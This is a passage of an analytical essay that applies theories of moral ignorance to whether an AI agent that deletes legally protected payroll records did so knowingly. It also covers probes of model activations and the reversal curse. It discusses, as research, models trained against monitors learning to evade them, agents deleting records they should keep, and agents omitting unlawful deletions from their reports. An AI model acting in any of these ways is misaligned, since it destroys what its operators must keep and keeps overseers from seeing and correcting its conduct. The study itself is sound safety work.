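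Levy's phrase about a large range of ordinary cues suggests averaging over situations, but investigators must still choose the situations, and their choice can change the verdict on the same model. The average of all four rows is about 51 per cent, so the agent passes a 50 per cent cut-off. If investigators exclude the direct question as leading, the other three rows average about 35 per cent and the agent fails. For an agent whose only job is to clear disks, the ordinary situations might be just the last two, which average 17 per cent.

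A defender can fairly answer that many useful distinctions have vague boundaries. A rule that came up in 98 of 100 clean-up runs would be accessible by any sensible standard, and one that came up in only four would not. But the verdict matters most in disputed cases, which will often fall between these extremes, and a developer who chose the cut-off after the harm could pick one that gave the verdict they wanted. Anyone who uses this standard should fix the cut-off and the list of situations in advance.

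Counting only accessible facts also weakens the argument from incentives. A developer can again gain by training an agent not to recall inconvenient rules during a task, since a low enough recall rate puts those rules below the cut-off. This is harder than before because the developer has to lower recall across all the situations on the list, including those where customers want the agent to remember the law. But an agent that only clears disks faces few situations of that kind.

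Looking only at the situation the agent was in, which might seem fairer than using averages, requires deciding how narrowly to describe that situation. Elga and Rayo warn that a table with very specific rows becomes a list of things the subject would do and explains nothing. "Clearing a disk" is a broad description, and "clearing a disk and seeing a folder called payroll" is a narrower one. The narrowest would include every word the model had read and written up to the moment it chose the folder. The activations at that moment either carried the rule or did not, so the recall rate would be either zero or 100 per cent. Asking whether the rule was accessible would then be the same as asking whether it was active.

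## The view that the fact must be active when the system acts

The philosophers Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen think that blameworthiness requires an occurrent belief, at the time of the act, that the act is wrong. Stored knowledge is not enough on their view, however easily the person could have recalled it. Zimmerman argued in 1997 that all blame goes back to some wrong done knowingly, and Robichaud (2025), reviewing Zimmerman's 2022 book *Ignorance and Moral Responsibility*, describes him as still defending that conclusion. The argument is about what people deserve, so only part of it helps in classifying an AI system's failures.

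### From blame to awareness

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) explains the argument with the example of John, who works at a fitness centre. He presses a button on the wall, thinking that it is a light switch. The button starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks her arm. Applied to John, the argument runs:

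1. John does not know that pressing the button will hurt anyone, so he cannot refrain from pressing it for that reason.
2. It is unfair to blame people for failing to do what nobody could reasonably have expected of them.
3. John is therefore to blame for Mary's injury only if he is to blame for his ignorance.
4. People cannot simply choose what to believe, so John is to blame for his ignorance only if he is to blame for some earlier act or omission that led to it, such as throwing away the operating booklet unread.
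5. The same reasoning applies to the booklet. If John did not realise that he ought to read it, he is to blame for throwing it away only if he is to blame for not realising this, and so on.
6. The chain can end only with something John did while aware that it was wrong.

Zimmerman supports the opening step by arguing that people who don't have a belief in mind can't intend to heed or ignore it. He concludes that they can't deliberately act on it or despite it, and that it plays no part in their reasons for acting.

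The argument would excuse a great many people. Zimmerman thinks that ignorance rarely results from something the person earlier did knowing it was wrong. Rosen argues that we can hardly ever be confident that it does, because, as Miller explains in *The Epistemic Condition*, people often persuade themselves at the last moment that what they want to do is permissible.

Rosen also denies that ease of access makes a difference. In *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance* (Rosen 1999), a man called Ed unknowingly trespasses while walking through unmarked woods. Somebody has put a map of the property lines in his backpack without his knowledge. He could discover his mistake by opening the pack, but he has no reason to look, and Rosen thinks he is not to blame. The payroll agent's weights are a little like Ed's backpack if nothing in the clean-up gives the agent a reason to think about employment law.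 The comparison isn't perfect, because Ed has never read the map, whereas the model did learn the rule.

Critics deny that a belief must be occurrent to play a part in someone's reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an example from Rik Peels, in which someone goes to the park thinking only about needing a break, though the belief that friends often gather there also helps explain the choice. But if that belief influenced the choice, it was presumably active without being conscious, like the cyclists' knowledge of how to steer. The example therefore doesn't count against a view that requires only that the belief be active.

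### What carries over to a machine

An engineer who asks whether the payroll deletion was misalignment or a mistake is not deciding whether the agent deserves anything. Retraining the agent is not a punishment, so it doesn't matter whether anyone could fairly have expected it to do better. The premise about fairness therefore doesn't apply, which removes the reason for caring whether a system can choose its beliefs.

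The argument's first step also applies to language models, as a claim about causes. A language model's actions result from its activations, so if those activations don't represent the retention rule, the rule can't be what stops the agent from deleting the folder. Training might still have given the agent a habit of leaving payroll folders alone, but that habit would protect the records without the agent considering the law.

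This gives the view a better foundation for AI systems than fairness does, because a reminder should help more if the rule was inactive than if it was already active. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes acting *from* ignorance, where the person would have acted differently with the knowledge, from acting *in* ignorance, where the knowledge would have made no difference. Philosophers usually excuse only acting from ignorance. An agent with no active rule might still have deleted the folder if somebody had reminded it, and then a reminder is the wrong remedy. To find out, engineers would have to repeat the job with the rule in the instructions.

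Tracing applies in part to AI systems. Suppose that early in the job the agent finds a file called "retention_policy", recognises that it may forbid some deletions, and skips it to save time. When the agent later deletes the payroll folder, it doesn't have the rule in mind, but its ignorance results from something it did knowingly. If the ignorance instead goes back to before the job, its source is training, which the developer carried out. In many cases, tracing would therefore lead to a person rather than the system.

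Rosen extends his argument to people who know all the facts but don't see that the facts matter morally, and this part should not carry over at all. His example is Bonnie, who elbows a parent with two children into the gutter and takes their taxi. She knows it is theirs and doesn't care. A few weeks earlier, a virus rewired her brain and removed her concern for other people, and she can defend her new outlook against every argument her neurologist puts to her. Rosen concludes that she is not to blame, because she doesn't know how much other people's interests matter and her ignorance isn't her fault.

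Training could do to a model what the virus did to Bonnie. A system that foresees harm and gives it no weight is one of the clearest cases of misalignment, and it would be absurd to call the harm it does a mistake just because the system never believed the harm was wrong. For AI systems, then, the view should require awareness of the harm but not awareness that the harm is wrong.

### Why Levy changed his mind

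Neil Levy similarly revised his account of human blame. In *Hard Luck* (2011), he agreed with Zimmerman and Rosen that a blameworthy person must have an occurrent belief that the act is wrong. In *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (2014), he required only awareness of the facts that give the act its moral significance, and he denied that the belief had to be occurrent.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the 2014 book for two objections to the older view. The first is that, on that view, people could protect themselves from blame by not thinking about whether what they were doing was wrong. The second is that people seem able to do wrong despite a belief that isn't on their minds. If John planned an attack on Mary and thought only about how to avoid detection, he would still be to blame, even if it never crossed his mind while planning that the attack was wrong.

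Levy changed his view less than it may seem. Garrett (2014), in a review of *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility*, says that Levy calls easily retrieved states conscious even though they might not be occurrent. Yet Levy's test also requires information to be shaping thought or behaviour, and in a passage that Caruso quotes he calls such information "occurrent". Most likely, Levy stopped requiring a conscious thought at the time of the act but still required the information to be active. He also continued to accept tracing, and in *Culpable ignorance*, his 2016 reply to Robichaud, he still defended the claim that people are to blame for their ignorance only if they passed up a chance to remedy it that they judged they ought to take.

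Levy doesn't think activity is enough by itself. He discusses an experiment by Uhlmann and Cohen, who asked people to choose between a man and a woman for the job of police chief. One candidate was streetwise and the other well educated. Whichever quality the man had, participants rated it as more important for the job. A preference for a man shaped their judgement, but they weren't aware of it and sincerely gave a different reason. Levy thinks they were not directly to blame for the sexism of their choice.

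A language model might similarly represent a harm in its activations while giving a different reason for the action in its chain of thought. The model might be excused under Levy's condition, but engineers who sort failures by remedy should not excuse it, because a reminder would only repeat information already in its activations.

### Sher and the dog in the van

George Sher attacked this whole view in *Who Knew?* (2009). He called it the searchlight view, on which responsibility "extends only as far as" a person's awareness of what they are doing (quoted in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*' review, "Who Knew"). In one of his cases, Alessandra goes to collect her children from school on a very hot day and leaves her dog, Sheba, in the van. The pick-up has never taken long, but this time a dispute about misbehaviour and punishment takes hours to sort out, and she forgets about the dog.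 When she gets back, Sheba is unconscious from the heat.

Sher thinks Alessandra is responsible for what happened. She bore the dog no ill will, and the blame can't be traced back to anything she did wrong earlier, since nobody could have predicted the dispute. On his account, people can be responsible for a wrong they didn't notice if they had evidence of it, their failure to notice fell below a reasonable standard, and the failure came from traits that make them who they are. In Alessandra's case, those traits might be her devotion to her children and her anxiety about conflict.

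Sher also explains why the searchlight view is tempting. People making a decision can use only what they are aware of, and it is easy to assume that anyone judging them later must consider only that too. An engineer investigating a deletion always judges from outside the decision, so asking only about the agent's active information needs some other justification, such as the difference in remedies.

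Levy and Matthew Talbert suggest that people's intuitions about Alessandra are unreliable because people see how badly things turned out and wrongly infer that she didn't care enough. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Murray and colleagues found in 2019 that ordinary judgements about forgetting depend mainly on whether the person had an adequate opportunity to remember, and less on how much they seemed to care. Levy also argues that remembering at the right moment is a matter of chance, which we can't reasonably expect people to control. This argument has some force in deciding what Alessandra deserves, but none in classifying a machine's failure.

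A better reply starts from a doubt, raised in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, about what "responsible" means in Sher's cases. In another of them, a daydreaming pilot steers a ferry onto rocks. Calling the pilot responsible might mean that he should lose his licence, or that his friends should think less of him, and these judgements may require different kinds of knowledge. Alessandra may be responsible in several such senses. But hardly anyone would say that she *knowingly* left the dog to suffer, and Sher would not say so either, since he argues that she is responsible without being aware. A definition of misalignment that depends on "knowingly" can therefore accept his verdict on Alessandra and still treat a forgotten fact as unknown at the time, even though somebody may have to answer for the mistake.

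### The view applied to a language model

On this view, a language model causes a harm knowingly only if the activations it used to choose the action represented that the action would cause that harm. Strictly applied, this means the payroll agent's activations would have to represent something closer to "deleting this folder destroys records the company must keep" than to the general rule alone. Establishing what a model's activations represent requires experiments, which are discussed later.

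On this view, the agent deleted the folder knowingly if its activations represented the rule, whether or not the rule had any effect, and unknowingly if they did not. Legal textbooks in the training data are no longer enough to make a mistake count as misalignment. Google DeepMind's example of glue on pizza can also count as a mistake, as long as nothing in the activations represented the glue as harmful to eat.

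The view also avoids having to choose a cut-off for recall. In the invented figures above, the rule came up in 30 of 100 clean-ups in which the agent saw a folder called "payroll". If the agent deleted the folder every time, then on the activity view it did so knowingly in those 30 runs and unknowingly in the other 70. That seems right, because what the model had in mind differed between runs even though the model itself was the same. However, investigators need evidence about the particular run, which a test of the model afterwards can't supply.

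### Which moment counts

An agent may work for hours and take hundreds of steps, each with some reasoning followed by a command. Suppose the payroll agent reads the folder's name at step 50, which activates the retention rule, and then moves on to other folders. At step 400 it deletes the payroll folder, but by then the rule is no longer active. Did it have the rule in mind *when it acted*?

The answer depends on what period "when it acted" covers. It might cover only the pass through the model that writes the folder's name in the command, all the reasoning for that step, or the whole run. The table compares this history with two others.

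| When the rule was active | Only the pass that writes the name counts | All the reasoning for step 400 counts | The whole run counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| At step 50 only | Unknowingly | Unknowingly | Knowingly |
| Early in the reasoning for step 400, but gone when the agent wrote the name | Unknowingly | Knowingly | Knowingly |
| When the agent wrote the name | Knowingly | Knowingly | Knowingly |

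Counting every fact that was active at any point in the run attributes too much knowledge to the system. Alessandra knew that Sheba was in the van when she parked, so on a similar reading she would have knowingly left the dog to suffer. An agent that runs for a week may read most of a company's files, and almost anything in them could have been active at some point. The view would then be hard to distinguish from the one that counts stored knowledge.

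A single pass is too narrow a window to count as the time when the system acts. By the time the agent writes the folder's name in the command, it may already have written "next, delete payroll" in its reasoning, and the last pass may do little more than copy the name. The rule could have been active the whole time the agent was deliberating but no longer active when it copied the name.

The compromise of counting the reasoning just before the command also fails if the agent made its decision earlier. For example, an agent might put the payroll folder on a deletion list at step 50, with the rule active, and simply work through the list at step 400. It would be odd to say that the agent deleted the folder unknowingly, just as it would be odd to say this of someone who plans a theft on Monday and carries it out on Friday while thinking about something else. If the agent only read the folder's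 name at step 50 and chose it for deletion at step 400, "unknowingly" is much more plausible.

The relevant moment is therefore when the agent settled on the deletion, which may be long before it carried it out. To find that moment, investigators have to work out which steps led to the deletion. They could, for instance, remove the folder from the list made at step 50 and see whether the agent still deletes it. But once they are tracing causes, it is harder to justify asking only whether the rule was present at the decisive step, and not whether it made any difference there.

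It is also unclear when the rule counts as gone. Later passes can usually draw on activations that the model computed for earlier text, so the representation from step 50 may still be accessible at step 400 even if nothing uses it. If that is enough to make the rule active, "active" begins to mean "accessible", and the old questions about ease of recall return. The rule can also be lost entirely, because agents on long jobs often replace the early part of their text with a summary, which may omit the rule. If the agent omitted it because it was an obstacle to finishing the job, Zimmerman and Rosen's tracing would apply, since the later ignorance would result from something the agent did while the rule was active.

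### Training the representation away

Under the activity view, a developer can gain by training its agents not to think, which it could not under the stored-knowledge view. Suppose a developer uses a probe to monitor its agents' activations and penalises every run in which an agent represents a harm and goes ahead anyway. Training can reduce the penalty by making the agents stop causing the harm, which is what the developer should want. But it can also do so by making them stop representing the harm, or represent it in a form that the probe can't read. Experiments have shown that models trained against a monitor can learn to evade it while continuing to misbehave.

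Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agents make 40 harmful deletions in a thousand clean-ups, and that they represent the harm in 30 of them. After training, they make 44 harmful deletions in a thousand clean-ups and represent the harm in only 4. By the view's standard, harms done knowingly have fallen by 87 per cent, although the agents do slightly more damage. If the probe is merely missing the representations, the developer has misapplied the standard, and a better probe could correct the count. But if the representations have disappeared, the count is accurate by that standard, which is a more serious problem for the view.

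When people avoid thinking about what they are doing, Zimmerman and Rosen can often trace the blame to that avoidance. Miller describes a bookkeeper, Tamias, who notices suspicious entries in his employer's spreadsheets, starts to wonder whether the company is smuggling something, and pushes the thought out of his mind. The company turns out to be trafficking people. Tamias didn't know this, but he knowingly ignored a warning, so his ignorance doesn't excuse him. The retrained agents never pushed a thought away. Their developer removed it, so the blame traces back to the developer. Blaming the developer may be right, but the agents' deletions still count as mistakes, even though the fault lies in their training and a reminder might not fix it.

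A defender could add that harm also counts as misalignment when training has removed the system's awareness of it. This would give the right verdict, but it would move the view towards Google DeepMind's intrinsic reasons, where the flaw in training decides the case instead of the system's active knowledge.

The developer could also keep the probe out of training and use it only to classify failures afterwards. This removes the direct pressure to hide or lose the representation, but ordinary training may have a similar effect. An agent rewarded for clearing disks quickly might at first represent the retention rule and override it, then after enough training delete the folder without representing the rule. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Zimmerman seems to exempt deliberate wrongs committed out of routine or habit from his requirement.

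## The view that the fact must play a part in the decision

Suppose that a probe finds the retention rule in the payroll agent's activations just before the deletion, but the agent still deletes the same folder at the same step when the rule is removed. If it is enough for a fact to be active, the agent deleted the folder knowingly. On a stricter view, the fact must also play a part in the decision. The agent chose by size and age alone, so on this view it did not delete the folder knowingly.

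### Why idle information seems irrelevant

People usually mention what someone knew to explain what that person did. For example, someone might say that a shopkeeper closed early because she knew a storm was coming. The retention rule doesn't explain what the payroll agent did in this way, because the agent would have done the same thing without it.

*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) points out that a dictionary carries a great deal of information but doesn't know any of it. The paper's own account of belief depends on whether a state is supposed to be true, not on whether the system uses it. Still, a dictionary obviously has no way of acting on its contents, and an idle pattern of activations has no effect on action either.

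A practical argument also supports this view. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, describe a medical agent that fails to ask a patient follow-up questions. It may be overconfident about the diagnosis, or it may be reluctant to bother the patient. These problems have different remedies, and the developer can tell which one to fix only by knowing which beliefs drove the agent's behaviour. Likewise, a payroll agent that considered the law and deleted the folder anyway has the wrong priorities. If the law played no part in the decision, the deletion doesn't show how much the agent cares about the law.

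Some engineers build the separation into their systems on purpose. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) describes agents for games in which some players hide their roles. A separate part of the system estimates who is hostile. In one setting the agents don't receive these estimates, although the system may keep them as a "shadow belief" for later analysis. An investigator reading the logs might find that the system had correctly rated a player as hostile and that the agent had later trusted that player. It would be odd to say that the agent had knowingly trusted an enemy.

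### Use as a condition on belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions that a representation inside a language model should meet, each to some degree, to count as a belief.

- **Accuracy:** what a probe reads from the representation is mostly true, on questions where the model ought to know the answer.
- **Coherence:** the readings fit together. If the model believes that Paris is in France, it should disbelieve that Paris is not in France, and rephrasing a sentence should make no difference.
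- **Uniformity:** the same method of reading works across subjects, from cities to numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein say that this condition is there for the investigator's benefit.
- **Use:** the model tends to use the representation, in the way one uses a belief, to work out what to write.

No single condition is enough. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to detect truth, and these scored over 80 per cent on a set of common facts. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent, so the probes had probably detected something that only correlated with truth in the original sentences.

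They illustrate use with a model that recommends an umbrella to someone going out in the rain. A researcher edits the activations so that the model represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as closer to false. If the model now recommends a newspaper instead, it was probably using the belief. Such tests are harder for beliefs than for grammar, because a belief's effect on the output depends on the system's goals. A model whose goal is to inform and one whose goal is to deceive will both do better with true beliefs, but they will write different things.

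The condition is that the model *tends* to use the representation, so it doesn't require the model to use every belief in every decision. A model might rely on the retention rule whenever it drafts advice for a personnel department and ignore it whenever it clears a disk. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore support the claim that information a model never uses is not a belief. The strict view needs the stronger claim that whenever a fact plays no part in a model's decision, the model doesn't know it on that occasion.

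Yamin and colleagues turned this requirement into two tests that need no access to a model's activations. They gave GPT-5 (at two reasoning settings), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout cases from four medical diagnosis tasks. In one session, each model stated the probability that the patient had the condition. In another, it saw the same evidence and chose to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

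If the stated probability sums up everything relevant that the model has picked up about the patient, anyone who knows that probability should learn nothing more about the diagnosis from the model's choice. All sixteen combinations of model and task failed this test. Adding the choice to the stated probability cut the error in predicting the true diagnosis by 15 per cent on average for Llama, and by about 5 per cent for DeepSeek and for GPT-5 on high reasoning. So the choices drew on some information that the stated probabilities left out.

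The other test checks whether choices shift in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises. They clearly did in nine of the sixteen combinations and clearly did not in only one. The models' stated beliefs are therefore a decent but incomplete guide to what they use to make choices. An investigator who only asked the payroll agent what it had believed could miss something that affected the deletion.

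### Acting as though one had observed a fact

*Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), a paper on deception by Francis Rhys Ward and co-authors, defines belief for a single decision and entirely by behaviour. As Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it, an agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that the proposition is false. In symbols, the two conditions are:

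1. D(π, e) = D(π′, e, φ true)
2. D(π′, e, φ true) ≠ D(π′, e, φ false)

Here φ is the proposition, such as "the law forbids deleting this folder". The setting, e, fixes everything in the situation that depends on chance, such as which files are on the server. The agent's policy, π, maps what it observes to what it does, and D is the resulting decision. The agent may have no way of observing whether φ is true, so π′ is the policy it would follow if it could, and "φ true" or "φ false" is what it would then observe. The first line means that the agent does what it would do if it observed that φ is true. The second means that the observation would make a difference to what the agent does.

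Sahbane and colleagues apply this to a small war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only the signaller knows which. Its opponent wants to attack only a weak signaller. A weak signaller would rather retreat, but it cares more about avoiding an attack, so it defends to look strong. The opponent's best policy is to attack only signallers that retreat. When a weak signaller defends, the opponent therefore doesn't attack. It would have done the same if it had seen that the signaller was strong, but it would have attacked if it had seen that the signaller was weak. It therefore falsely believes that the signaller is strong.

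The definition gives a strange result for the payroll deletion if the only decision is whether to delete. The agent deleted the folder, so it counts as having believed that this was illegal only if it would delete the folder on observing that deletion is illegal and keep it on observing that deletion is legal. Only a saboteur would behave like that. An agent that broke the law for convenience would delete the folder either way, so it would not count as believing that it was breaking the law.

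Describing the decision D in more detail helps with the agent that left the payroll folder until last because of the rule. If D also covers the order of the deletions, this agent satisfies both conditions, because it would have deleted the folder sooner had it observed that deletion was legal. But the investigator chooses how much detail to include in D, and the verdict can change with that choice.

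The definition can also attribute beliefs to agents that don't have them. Suppose an agent leaves alone any folder whose legal status it hasn't checked. It acts as though it had observed that deleting the folder is illegal, and it would delete the folder if it observed that doing so was legal. Under the definition, the agent believes that deletion is illegal, even though it has no idea whether it is.

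Other behavioural measures give a different result. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) counts a model as believing what it consistently says when asked. By that measure, the payroll agent believed in the retention rule all along.

### Hyman on acting for a reason

The philosopher John Hyman connects knowledge with action more loosely. *The Distinction in Kind between Knowledge and Belief* (Antognazza, 2020) describes Hyman's account of knowledge as "the ability to be guided by the facts". On this account, someone knows a fact if and only if they can do something for the reason that it is so. For example, a passenger who knows that their train is cancelled can take the bus because it is cancelled, whereas a passenger who wrongly thinks so can take the bus only because they think it is cancelled.

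*Is Knowledge the Ability to ϕ for the Reason that P?* (2014) objects that the account is too broad, because people can act for the reason that something is true without knowing that it is. The paper argues that this happens in some Gettier cases, in which someone has good grounds for a true belief but is right partly by luck.

On Hyman's account, people can know a fact without acting on it, as long as they are able to act on it, just as a swimmer sitting in an armchair is still able to swim. If someone asked the payroll model to check the plan, it could object to a deletion because the law forbids it, so it seems to know the rule even during a clean-up in which the rule doesn't affect its decisions. Hyman's account therefore fits better with the claim that stored knowledge is enough than with the claim that knowledge has to be used.

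Hyman's definition of belief leaves the same gap. He defines believing something as being disposed to act as one normally would if one knew it. *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief* (2023) suggests that belief in artificial systems is similar, a disposition to reason and act in ways consistent with the proposition. A system can have either disposition without exercising it.

### The indifferent agent

Suppose an agent's activations represent that deleting the folder is unlawful, and the agent works out that the company may have to pay a fine and that former employees may lose the only proof of what they earned. It deletes the folder only because the folder is large, and would have deleted it at the same step without this information.

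Under a simple causal test, a fact plays a part in a decision only if the agent would have chosen differently without it. By this test, the harm done by the agent that is indifferent to it is excused as a mistake, while the agent that left the payroll folder until last, and so showed at least some respect for the law, did harm knowingly. This is the wrong way round, since indifference to a foreseen harm is a clear case of misalignment.

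An example in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) shows what has gone wrong. Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. Under the paper's test, roughly, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would be just as good for the agent were that outcome guaranteed anyway. If Bob were certain to get the insurance money, he would have no reason to burn the garage, so he intended to get the money. If Alice's car were certain to be destroyed anyway, he would still want to light the fire, so he didn't intend to destroy the car, although he knew that he would.

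The indifferent agent is in Bob's position, with the payroll records in place of the car. Checking whether the harm made a difference to the choice is a reasonable way to find out what the agent was trying to achieve. But it is a poor test of knowledge, because it would count Bob as ignorant of something he knew.

Bob also fails the second condition of the 2023 definition, since he would light the fire whether or not the car was in danger. That needn't mean he has no belief about the car. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, say that under the definition an agent's belief of this kind is "unidentifiable from its behavior", so the agent may still have it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* also has a definition of intention based on the agent's own picture of what causes what, and Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of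 Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, represent beliefs in the same way. On that approach, Bob can believe that the car will burn even if the belief makes no difference to what he does.

Yamin and colleagues' framework covers only agents whose beliefs about the unknown facts affect how they compare at least two actions, so it excludes wholly indifferent agents. That is sensible for testing whether a model's stated probabilities guide its diagnoses, but it means that the tests can't show what an agent knows about something it doesn't care about at all.

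### Unread facts and unweighted facts

A represented fact can be idle in two ways. It is *unread* if no later computation takes it as input, and *unweighted* if later computations do take it as input but the agent gives it no weight when comparing its options. The indifferent agent's fact is unweighted. The rule in the case at the start of this section could have been either.

A toy calculation with invented figures shows why the choice alone can't separate the two. Suppose an agent scores the deletion of a folder as the value of the space freed minus *w* times the seriousness of the harm, and deletes the folder if the score is above zero. The weight *w* is how heavily the agent counts the harm. The freed space is worth 10.

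| Agent | Score if the harm is 6 | Score if the harm is 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Minds the harm (*w* = 1) | 4, deletes | −2, spares the folder |
| Reads about the harm but gives it no weight (*w* = 0) | 10, deletes | 10, deletes |
| Never reads about the harm (no harm term) | 10, deletes | 10, deletes |

At a harm of 6, all three agents delete the folder, and all three would have deleted it without the fact. The simple causal test therefore excuses even the first agent, which gave the harm some weight but cared more about losing the space. If the harm is increased enough, the first agent spares the folder, which sets it apart from the other two. Increasing the harm can't distinguish those two from each other, because multiplying the harm by zero and leaving it out always give the same score.

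An unread rule and an unweighted rule differ in what happens before the options are scored. Herrmann and Levinstein explain that a language model picks its next token from the numbers in its last layer at the last position in the text, so anything represented earlier has to reach that point to have an effect. An unread rule might appear in the activations at the word "payroll" and go no further. An unweighted rule affects something else in the computation, such as a prediction that the company will be fined, but the part that ranks the options doesn't use that prediction. If removing the rule changed nothing later in the computation, it would make no sense to say that the agent had considered it and given it no weight.

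### Signs that the agent read the fact

Since the choice doesn't show whether the fact played a part, investigators have to look at other things the agent does, such as giving warnings. An agent might write "this folder contains payroll records, which the company may have to keep" and then delete the folder anyway. A warning written before the deletion is fairly good evidence, because the model can read it when it issues the command. One that first appears in the final report is weaker, since the law may have entered the model's reasoning only then.

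Concealment is even better evidence. Suppose an agent deletes folders equally readily whether or not the deletion is lawful, but omits 40 of 50 unlawful deletions from its reports and only 1 of 50 lawful ones (these figures are also invented). It must be telling the two kinds apart somehow. If it stops hiding the unlawful deletions when investigators remove the legal fact from its activations, it was using that fact to decide what to hide. If D in the 2023 definition includes the report as well as the deletion, this agent satisfies both conditions after all, even though the legal fact affected only what it reported.

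An agent's explanations are less reliable. If asked a day later, the model may work out from the folder's name that the deletion was unlawful, and say that it knew this at the time. The model may also be dishonest. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if the feedback is perfect. An agent that says what its evaluators would judge to be true can do just as well in training as one that says what it believes.

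Changing what the agent reads can also give misleading results, as one of Ward and colleagues' tests of GPT-4 shows. GPT-4 translated a French text that gave instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The added sentence probably alerted GPT-4 to what the text was, though a naive reading of the test would be that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user, because it changed its behaviour once that outcome was guaranteed. Similarly, telling the agent in the payroll case that the records are exempt from the retention rule might remind it that the rule exists. A fairer comparison would mention the rule in both runs and change only whether the records are exempt.

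### An amended version

The case of the indifferent agent shows that "played a part in the decision" can't mean "changed the decision". A weaker version of the view can survive. It holds that a system causes harm knowingly if the fact that makes the action harmful reached the process that chose the action, so that it could have counted against the action, even if the system gave it no weight.

To test whether a fact "could have counted", we can keep everything the agent had worked out about the deletion and replace only its ranking of outcomes with one that respects the law. The indifferent agent would now spare the folder, because it had already predicted the fine and the lost records. An agent that had the fact but left it unread would still delete the folder, because the harm was never among the outcomes it compared. The test therefore picks out the cases where the fault lies in the system's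 aims, which was the original reason for asking whether the agent used the fact.

Hyman's account supports the same conclusion. It requires only that the agent can do *something* for the reason that the deletion is unlawful, which need not be sparing the folder. An agent that hides the deletion because it is unlawful is guided by that fact, even though the fact doesn't stop it from deleting the folder.

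The imagined swap assumes that a model predicts outcomes in one place and ranks them in another. Real language models may not separate the two so neatly, and Herrmann and Levinstein stress that nobody has a good overall picture of how a model gets from what it represents to what it writes. Where prediction and ranking are mixed, there may be no clear answer to whether a fact went unread or was read but given no weight. An agent that issues no warnings, hides nothing and gives no reasons is also very hard to classify from the outside, so investigators would have to trace the fact through its activations.

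Developers could game the amended view, much as they could game the activity view. They could train agents so that the legal fact still registers but no longer affects their decisions. Google DeepMind would presumably regard that training as an intrinsic reason for the harm.

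## Evidence that models store facts they do not call up

The payroll model could state the retention rule when asked, but may not have recalled it while clearing the disk. Kate's exam suggests that people can store a fact and fail to recall it, but it isn't obvious that language models can. A model that produces a fact under one prompt but not another may have learned only part of the fact, so that it had nothing to recall under the second prompt. Since 2023, researchers have been trying to distinguish failures of recall from incomplete learning.

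### The reversal curse

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained models on facts about made-up celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The name always came first for some celebrities, and the description always came first for others. They then gave the largest version of GPT-3 the descriptions and asked for the names. It answered 96.7 per cent correctly when the description had come first in training, and none when the name had. For the celebrities whose names had come first, it gave the right name no higher a probability than a random name from the training data.

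GPT-4 showed a similar gap for real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time. When Berglund and colleagues gave it the parents it had named and asked for the famous child, it succeeded only 33 per cent of the time, even with ten attempts at each question. For instance, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name her son when given her name. This evidence is weaker because the researchers didn't know what was in GPT-4's training text, and OpenAI may have trained the model to avoid revealing information about individuals.

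The correct answers in the trained direction show that GPT-3 had stored something, and the chance-level probabilities suggest that the reversed question did not call it up. But GPT-3 may have stored only a one-way association. Training on "A is B" might teach a model to continue from A to B but not from B to A. In that case GPT-3 had never learned to say who directed the film, so its failure differs from Kate's, whose panic masked an ability she had. GPT-4 easily reverses a sentence that is in its prompt, so the problem isn't one of logic.

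Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found some support for the one-way explanation. They used training methods that overcome the curse by hiding words and making the model fill them in. Their best model answered 86.4 per cent of reversed questions about the invented celebrities correctly, but accuracy fell to zero if training never required the model to predict the celebrity's name. Even in the models that succeeded, the activations for a fact and for its reverse were far apart, as if each model had stored two separate entries. These were small models, and the tests could have missed a more complicated link between the entries.

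Changing a model's training data can reduce the reversal curse. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, raised a small model's success on reversed questions from almost zero to 50 per cent this way. The curse is also much weaker in large recent models. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested thirteen models on facts from Wikipedia. Of the facts that their test counted as stored in GPT-5, the model recalled 82.9 per cent when asked in Wikipedia's order and 74 per cent when asked in reverse. Letting it reason first cut the gap from nine points to two.

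In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the thirteen models, and were easier for nine of them. This doesn't establish Calderon and colleagues' conclusion that the models have the association in both directions and merely fail to recall it in one, because the options let a model answer using only the forward association. Asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, a model given "Oasis" as an option can start from Oasis and check where that band first played. Written reasoning allows the same workaround, because a model can list bands and check each one. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) report in *Thinking to Recall* that models' reasoning on factual questions tends to list candidate answers.

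### Combining two facts

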